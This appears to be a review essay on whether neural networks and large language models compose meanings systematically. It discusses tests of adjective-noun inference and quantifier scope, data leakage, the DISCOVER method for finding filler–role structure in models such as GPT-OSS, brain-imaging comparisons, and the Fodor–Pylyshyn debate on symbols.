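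An earlier paper by Ross and others, *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024), found that recent models came within one standard deviation of the average human rating for up to 95 percent of the pairs, but matched the full spread of ratings for at most 75 percent. Pairs with an unusual inference were especially hard, such as "homemade cat", which presumably means a toy rather than a real cat.

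A model could get new pairs right by analogy, without composing their meanings. It could judge that a counterfeit scarf is a scarf because scarves are accessories like watches, and counterfeit watches are watches. Ross and colleagues wrote a program that does this, using human ratings for 279 common pairs. On the pairs missing from C4, its distance from people was 0.25 at best, clearly worse than Llama's. It also succeeded and failed on different pairs than Llama did. They conclude that analogy is not enough and that both people and Llama probably compose. The argument is weaker for Llama, which may have learned about far more than 279 pairs and could draw much better analogies than the program.

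Other tests of inference used models that are now old. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested phrases like "small elephant". A small elephant is an elephant and an animal but not a small animal, whereas a red car is also a red vehicle. Twelve models, including versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 with at most 14 billion weights, scored between 33.3 and 42.7 percent. Five scored exactly 33.3 percent, the score a program gets by always giving the same answer if the two answers are equally common. The paper gives no human score.

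Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, tested the ambiguity that LUNAR had resolved by word order. "A child climbed every tree" can mean that one child climbed them all or that a different child may have climbed each tree. People prefer the first reading. Fang and colleagues measured the probability each model gave a sentence after a story that fitted one reading or the other. Most of the models that showed a preference, including GPT-2 and a 7-billion-weight Llama model, leaned toward the second reading. For "Every child climbed a tree", the models, like people, preferred the reading that follows word order, in which the children may have climbed different trees. The method is indirect, since a story can make a sentence more probable for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

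### Why nobody can certify a new combination

Ross and colleagues used C4 because the models' developers had not disclosed the real training data. A pair absent from C4 may well occur in text that only the developer has. Publishing the data would not fully solve this problem. Schmidt and colleagues point out that even public training data, such as OLMo 2's, is too large to search for anything beyond exact matches. A search for "fake reef" will not find a page about artificial reefs, from which a model could learn the same thing. They therefore did not claim that their questions were new to the models, and tested only whether a model that knows the parts can handle the whole.

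Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call the problem combination leakage. Because of it, "jump twice" is not a new combination for a language model, though it was for the networks of 2018.

Leakage can make a score too high, but it is hard to see how it could make one too low, so it casts doubt on successes more than on failures. Llama's good ratings for "counterfeit scarf" may be partly due to text that Ross and colleagues could not search, but GPT-4o-mini's score of 0.09 on CompoST's hard questions needs another explanation.

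Evelo and colleagues get around the problem by replacing words with arbitrary letters. Xu and colleagues propose instead showing a model the complete set of examples and asking for a program that reproduces it. In their task, each input is a string of four letters, such as ADEH, and each output is a four-by-four grid. Each letter fixes the contents of four cells. Each position has two possible letters, so there are sixteen strings.

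A program can list all sixteen strings with their grids. Each entry has 4 letters and 16 cells, so the list contains 16 × 20 = 320 items. A program that uses the structure needs only a table of eight letters and the four cells each one fixes, which is 8 × 5 = 40 items. Xu and colleagues score the shorter program 100 and the list 0, with a penalty for every wrong grid.

o3-mini scored 95.7 when each letter controlled one row of the grid, 57.1 when it controlled a square block, 27.3 for a column and 0.7 for four scattered cells. The last score means that its programs were little more than lists. The rule is equally strict in all four versions, so the model found the structure only when the layout made it easy to see. GPT-4o scored 0 in every version because its programs got nearly all the grids wrong. Both models are old by now, and Xu and colleagues do not report how people do.

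### Older failures and newer models

The failures on CompoST, on "small elephant" and on quantifier scope all come from models that their developers have since replaced. None of these studies includes a model from 2026, so their results don't establish the limits of current systems. CompoST is worth repeating, because a model that reasons at length before answering might well use the parts in the prompt better than GPT-4o-mini did.

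Negation, by contrast, remains a problem even for much newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated the answer they should have excluded, at rates similar to those of older and smaller models. Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights did slightly better than both. OpenAI and Anthropic have released further models since.

Other recent results point the opposite way. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Such a proof is a long chain of new expressions, and one misplaced "not", or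 two quantifiers in the wrong order, can break a step. The systems that wrote these proofs can therefore handle exact logical structure at great length. But the author of a proof can check and revise it, whereas most of the tests above record a single quick answer, and a system that can compose may not do so every time it is asked a question.

### What the tests can measure

The computational linguist Shalom Lappin draws a harsher conclusion in *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* (2025), writing that Transformers learn "superficial patterns of inference" and do not acquire stable reasoning abilities. Lappin cites studies from 2019 to 2024, some of which showed that models do badly on inference tests when someone changes the test data in unexpected ways. The negation results support this view, since a favorite alternative answer is the sort of shortcut Lappin describes. The proofs count against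 it, at least as a claim about all Transformers.

Lappin does not think building symbolic structure into networks is the remedy. Adding grammatical trees to BERT improved its scores on most tasks by only one or two percentage points. He sees more promise in systems that keep a network and a symbolic program separate. In one experiment, GPT-4o translated optimization problems into code for a mathematical solver, which worked much better than letting it solve them itself. This is close to LUNAR's division of labor, with a learned model in place of the hand-written parser.

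In *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models* (2026), Elena Callegari and Annika Simonsen argue that linguistic tests can measure what a language model can do but do not support conclusions about its competence. They distinguish competence, the knowledge of language in a speaker's mind, from performance, what the speaker does with it. Linguists designed their classic tests to reveal human competence. Language models do not learn language as people do, so they may give the same answers without having the same kind of knowledge, just as birds and airplanes fly by different means.

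The objection applies well to Fang and colleagues' study, which uses theories of human sentence processing to interpret GPT-2's preferences. It hardly affects CompoST, where a query either returns the right people or does not. If a model can fail a test without lacking human competence, it can also pass one without having it, so Llama's humanlike ratings of "counterfeit scarf" would be weak evidence that it composes meanings as people do.

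*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) disputes a different assumption, that knowing a language means knowing rules. It lists COGS among the tests for rules in language models, and notes that these models produce coherent text far better than any purely symbolic system, although they contain no hard-coded rules. On this view, it is not a problem if a model usually composes meanings but makes exceptions.

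A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the relevant information. Dhar and colleagues found information about the right answers even in the internal vectors of models that failed their entailment questions, but could not show that the models used it.

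## DISCOVER: looking for symbolic structure inside neural networks

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing it inside the model and seeing whether the answer changes too. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, August 2026) applies this test to the structure of sentences, programs and arithmetic problems. The researchers wanted to know whether ordinary networks store structure in the way that Smolensky, one of the paper's four authors, proposed in 1990, by multiplying each filler by its role and adding the results. They call their method DISCOVER and first applied it to recurrent networks in 2019.

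### Reversing a list of letters

McCoy and colleagues' simplest example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. An encoder turns the list into one vector of 64 numbers, and a decoder writes the reversed list from that vector. They trained ten copies of the network, and all ten got every list in the test set right. The vector must therefore contain the letters and their order, although nobody could tell this by looking at the 64 numbers.

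DISCOVER has four steps:

1. Guess the fillers and roles. Here the fillers are the letters, and the roles are their positions in the list.
2. Fit a formula to the encoder's vectors. The formula is W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b, where each f is the vector of a filler and each r the vector of its role. These have 20 numbers each, so their tensor product has 400. The matrix W turns the 400 numbers into 64, and b is a fixed vector. Training adjusts f, r, W and b until the formula's results are as close as possible to the encoder's vectors.
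3. Use the formula to compute vectors for new lists, and give these to the decoder in place of the encoder's own.
4. Count how often the decoder still writes the whole reversed list correctly.

McCoy and colleagues tried five guesses about the roles. The table shows the role each letter of Q M Z C has under each guess and how well the formula worked for reversal.

| Roles | Q | M | Z | C | Result |
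|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position from the start | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Poor |
| Position from the end | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | Nearly perfect |
| Both positions | 1st, 4th | 2nd, 3rd | 3rd, 2nd | 4th, 1st | At least 99.98% in every copy |
| Neighboring letters | none, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, none | Worse than both positions |
| Same role for all | present | present | present | present | Poor |

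Positions from the end work better than positions from the start, probably because the decoder has to begin with the last letter.

A good fit is informative because the formula is very restrictive. If the roles are positions from the start and E is the vector of a list, the formula requires that

E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z)

The two Qs and the two Ss cancel, which leaves V first, M second and Z third. A network could assign vectors to lists in countless ways that break this rule. The formula's success also doesn't come just from having many adjustable numbers, because the scheme with both positions has only 21 roles and fits better than the scheme based on neighboring letters, which has 729.

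McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with four network designs, including Transformers, and three tasks: copying, reversing and interleaving letters from the two ends of a list. With both positions as roles, average accuracy was 97.3 percent in the worst of the twelve cases and above 99 percent in the rest. They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. The formula worked reasonably well for these networks even when all letters had the same role. The networks apparently learn to store structure when their task requires it.

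### Full stops in seven language models

A large language model has no single vector for a sentence, because each layer produces one vector per word or punctuation mark. McCoy and colleagues assumed that the full stop's vector would summarize the sentence, since it is the first that can draw on all the words. They tested this in seven models with public weights, among them Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. For each model, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from the full stop's vector, then gave that network DISCOVER's vectors instead.

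The reconstruction was perfect for sentences like "The spy helped the poet", which have the roles subject, verb and object. Any of the 80 nouns could be either subject or object, so the words alone were not enough to determine who had helped whom.

The results for more varied sentences, including passives and subordinate clauses, are less favorable to the idea that the models store grammar. McCoy and colleagues found that roles based on word order fit the models much better than roles based on grammatical position. Word order alone does not show who did what. In "The poet was helped by the spy", the poet comes first but is the one who received the help.

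They suspected that their test had caused this, because the reconstructing network had to write the words in order. So they trained new networks to write out the sentence's grammatical analysis instead. Word order still fit best, and they concluded that the vectors of full stops mainly store the sequence of words. They suggested that the vectors of other words may contain the grammar.

These experiments also cannot show that a language model uses the structure, because they relied on a newly trained network to read it. McCoy and colleagues addressed both problems with a larger experiment on GPT-OSS.

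### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS four kinds of task: solving arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 * 3, drawing conclusions from two premises, predicting the output of short Python programs, and changing sentences from active to passive, from past to present tense, or from statement to question. At all 25 layers, they replaced the model's vectors for the words, numbers and symbols of each problem with vectors from the formula, but kept its vectors for the fixed instructions. GPT-OSS then produced the answer itself.

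The most successful guess was that each word's vector contains the word itself and all the earlier ones, and that each role combines two positions. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector of "helped" would contain "spy" in the role "subject noun, relative to the verb". GPT-OSS's accuracy with its own vectors was 76 percent on the logic problems, 94 percent on passives and above 96 percent on the other tasks, and it was at most 2.36 percentage points lower with vectors built from these roles. Roles based on word order did worse on every task, so the vectors GPT-OSS uses for these tasks seem to contain more grammatical information than its vectors for full stops do.

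For each task, however, McCoy and colleagues wrote the procedure that assigned every word its role, such as "adjective modifying the object". They say they deliberately guessed the roles in advance so that they could study how networks store information separately from which information they store. Soulos and others had published a version in 2020 that works out the roles itself.

They also acknowledge that a good fit does not prove that a network uses exactly the roles in the formula. If a network stored only positions from the start, a formula with positions from both ends would still fit it perfectly, because the extra positions could go unused. The formula also covers all the major known schemes for binding fillers to roles in vectors, so DISCOVER cannot tell which of them a network uses. The results support the general claim that these networks store fillers in roles, but they are weaker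 evidence about which roles the networks use.

### Moving "clever" from one noun to another

Because the formula is a sum, McCoy and colleagues could change one part of a structure by subtracting one filler–role pair and adding another. In the earlier example of Smolensky's method, "cats chase dogs" is (3, 4, 4, 7). Subtracting "cats as subject", (2, 2, 1, 1), and adding "dogs as subject", (1, 1, 3, 3), gives (2, 3, 6, 9), the vector for "dogs chase dogs".

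To change "The spy helped the clever poet" into "The clever spy helped the poet", they subtracted "clever" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject:

new vector = old vector − W(clever ⊗ object adjective) + W(clever ⊗ subject adjective)

In GPT-OSS they had to do this for every vector that should contain "clever". They counted an edit as successful if the model then answered as though the second sentence had been its input. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 percent. Some of the results were:

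- Changing −2 + 3 * −4 into −2 + 8 * −4, so that the answer changes from −14 to −34, and similar edits: 97.8 percent.
- Moving an adjective from the object to the subject: 98.0 percent.
- Moving a relative clause in the same way: 95.8 percent.
- Moving a prepositional phrase in the same way: 89.2 percent.

When the researchers edited only the changed word's own vectors, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new position worked much less often. This suggests that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mainly in that word's own vectors and spreads the sentence structure over the vectors of many words. In another experiment, edits that followed a sentence's grammar worked well, while edits that followed only its word order mostly failed.

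The edits are the strongest evidence in the paper, because they show that GPT-OSS's answers depend on the structure. They also bear on Fodor and McLaughlin's 1990 objection that the parts of a tensor product are not really present in the network and so cannot cause anything. Editing one part of the sum changes the answer as changing that part of the sentence would. A defender of the objection could reply that each edit changes all the numbers in a vector, so no separate symbol causes the change. The objection would then depend on where a network stores its symbols rather than on what they do.

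### Filler–role pairs that DISCOVER had not seen

A network could also store structure unsystematically, with arbitrary, unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticized earlier networks for this. DISCOVER could fit such a network by memorizing a vector for each pair, so McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while fitting the formula. For example, none of the lists used for fitting had C in third place.

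If the network doesn't combine fillers and roles systematically, DISCOVER can only guess where the unfamiliar pairs belong. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the pairs for A, C and D are new. The places of M, Q and W are known, and the other three letters can fill the remaining places in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so a guess is right one time in six. DISCOVER did much better than chance for nearly all the networks, including the full stops of all seven language models. The exceptions were an ordinary Transformer trained on interleaving and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. As a check, McCoy and colleagues applied the method to artificial networks whose structure they knew, and it succeeded with new pairs only when the network combined fillers and roles systematically.

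They withheld the pairs only from DISCOVER. The networks had already trained on lists with C in third place, so the test shows that their vectors are systematic for combinations they were trained on, but not that they could handle new ones, which SCAN and COGS tested.

Networks often failed COGS's tests of known words in new roles, where a network with systematic vectors might be expected to succeed. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop such vectors only for combinations they have encountered. They compare this with a word-vector program, which is a table with one vector per word. In a well-known example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". If "queen" had never occurred in the training text, its vector would have stayed arbitrary, because only training produces the pattern.

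### What the formula leaves out

DISCOVER describes the vectors a network produces, but not how the network computes them. Most networks have no operation that multiplies fillers with roles, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the networks calculate tensor products. They compare themselves to a biologist who describes a finished feather and leaves others to explain how it grew.

The formula also covers only part of what a sentence means. The pairs "every" as determiner, "dog" as subject and "barks" as verb preserve the sentence "Every dog barks", but they don't state that if an individual is a dog, it barks. The formula stores something like a grammatical analysis, which the rest of the network has to interpret. The logic problems come closest to testing this, since GPT-OSS had to use words such as "all", "no" and "some" correctly. It did so about as well with the formula's vectors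 as with its own, but the experiment doesn't show how the model drew its conclusions.

McCoy and colleagues add that a simple symbolic program could solve every task they used. Most uses of language also require loose, statistical judgments, which the researchers leave to later work.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), by Yang, Campbell and colleagues, examines attention heads, the components of a Transformer that control which earlier words it draws information from. The researchers used patterns such as "cat mat cat, pen hat pen, sun map", which a model should continue with "sun", and identified three kinds of heads. Heads in the early layers represent each word by its place in the pattern, so that "sun" becomes something like "first item". Heads in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict that the first item should come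 next, and heads in the late layers retrieve the corresponding word, "sun". This resembles a program with variables, though the patterns are much simpler than the structure of most sentences.

### Swapped sentences in the brain

If networks store who did what to whom, their vectors might also resemble how people represent sentences. Many studies have found that Transformer vectors predict brain activity during reading. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a 2021 study found they predicted nearly all of the predictable activity, but that a 2024 reanalysis attributed much of this success to how the researchers had divided the data and to basic features of the recordings.

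In ordinary text, sentences with different meanings usually contain different words, so a model can match brain activity using vocabulary alone. For *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) therefore wrote 108 sentences in six groups, using mostly the same words within each group. (This is James Fodor, not the philosopher Jerry Fodor.) One group includes both "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read the sentences in a brain scanner.

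For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar each model's representations of the sentences were. They correlated the two sets of similarities, and did the same with similarity ratings from 502 other people. The table gives the correlations for the 918 pairs within the groups. A negative number means pairs with more similar model representations tended to have less similar brain activity.

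| Model | Brain activity | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Five Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the relations in the sentence | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word vectors for each role | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate the similarity | not tested | 0.838 |

The Transformers matched the brain better than the averaged word vectors did, but worse than the two models that explicitly represent roles. The Transformers' representations of swapped sentences were too similar.

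The differences between the models are statistically clear, but even the best correlation with brain activity is small. The second group's ratings had almost no correlation with the readers' brain activity, which the researchers call surprising. In the reviews published with *When word order matters*, one reviewer noted that the role-based models matched the visual areas of the brain best, so part of the match may reflect how the sentences looked. The researchers replied that when they controlled for activity in those areas, the four models kept the same pattern. The reviewer also pointed out that a Transformer did better than all the other models when all pairs of sentences were compared.

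James Fodor and colleagues emphasize that they have not shown that Transformers lack information about roles. GPT-4 matched people's ratings better than any other model. The model that matched the brain best also depended on GPT-4 to label the roles in each sentence.

The scanner study's results are compatible with DISCOVER's, because two vectors can be very similar and still store the roles exactly. In the small example of Smolensky's method, the vectors for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have a cosine of 0.97, yet unbinding recovers the right subject from each. The scanner study therefore suggests that roles affect the overall similarity of sentences less in these Transformers than in the brain.

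In *No country for old linguists* (2026), the neuroscientist Elliot Murphy argues that similar representations can narrow down the possible mechanisms but cannot identify one. A mismatch is equally weak evidence. McCoy and colleagues suggest applying DISCOVER to brain recordings, which would test directly whether the brain stores fillers in roles.

### Representations and behavior

DISCOVER examines representations, while most of the tests in earlier sections examined behavior. Vegner and colleagues warn that behavior alone can mislead, and give an example from animal psychology. Researchers trained animals to match one pair of identical shapes with another, and took success as a sign that the animals understood the relation "same". Later experiments showed that some animals were responding only to how varied the items in a display were.

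The opposite mistake is possible with children, who may ignore a hidden toy even though they know it still exists. If McCoy and colleagues are right, many of the network failures described in earlier sections could be similar, but nobody has yet applied their full set of tests to a network that fails on COGS or SLOG.

Griffiths, Brenden Lake, McCoy and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion about networks in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* Besides the evidence from meta-learning, they cite evidence of productivity, such as a finding that about 67 percent of GPT-2's sentences have a grammatical structure that appears nowhere in its training data.

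Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether the networks contain symbols. They say the networks might implement traditional symbolic systems or be entirely different from them, but are probably somewhere in between. They call for research on the inner workings of networks and a clearer philosophical account of when one system implements another. DISCOVER provides some of that research but does not answer the philosophical question.

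### What a defender of the 1988 argument can still say

Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted that a network with human abilities would turn out to implement a symbolic system. A defender of their view can read DISCOVER's results as confirmation, since networks learned to store symbols without being designed to.

McCoy and colleagues agree that the results count against eliminating symbols from theories of thought, but they reject the word "implementation" because they think networks only approximate symbolic systems, a position Smolensky took in 1988. One reason is that their edits to GPT-OSS failed about a tenth of the time. Another is that the reconstructing network recovered 71 percent of the complex sentences from GPT-OSS's middle-layer vectors at full stops, but 96 percent from DISCOVER's versions of those vectors, although it had trained only on the real ones. They conclude that the real vectors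 contain the structure in a noisy form, which DISCOVER's formula cleans up.

A defender can reply that every physical symbol system is noisy and that the noise does not belong in the theory. This reply would fail if the deviations from the formula were useful, for example if they helped a network combine strict rules with loose associations. McCoy and colleagues think this is likely but have not shown it.

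The defender's other argument is that a theory must explain why minds are always systematic. The letter networks are relevant because the same kind of structure appeared in all ten copies of each, in all four designs, which is hard to dismiss as a coincidence. But the structure appeared because the task rewarded it, and the comparison with word vectors implies that a network's design need not extend it to new combinations.

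The defender can also point to the training data. McCoy and colleagues and Griffiths and colleagues both say that networks may learn symbolic structure partly because symbolic systems produced their data. If people think in structured symbols, a language model may have learned that structure from the text they wrote. Griffiths and colleagues add that a person learns a language from an estimated 10 to 100 million words, whereas large language models train on trillions of words or pieces of words. They also say that networks trained on a human amount of text have much weaker language abilities. McCoy and colleagues accept that learning from that amount may require a built-in disposition toward symbols.
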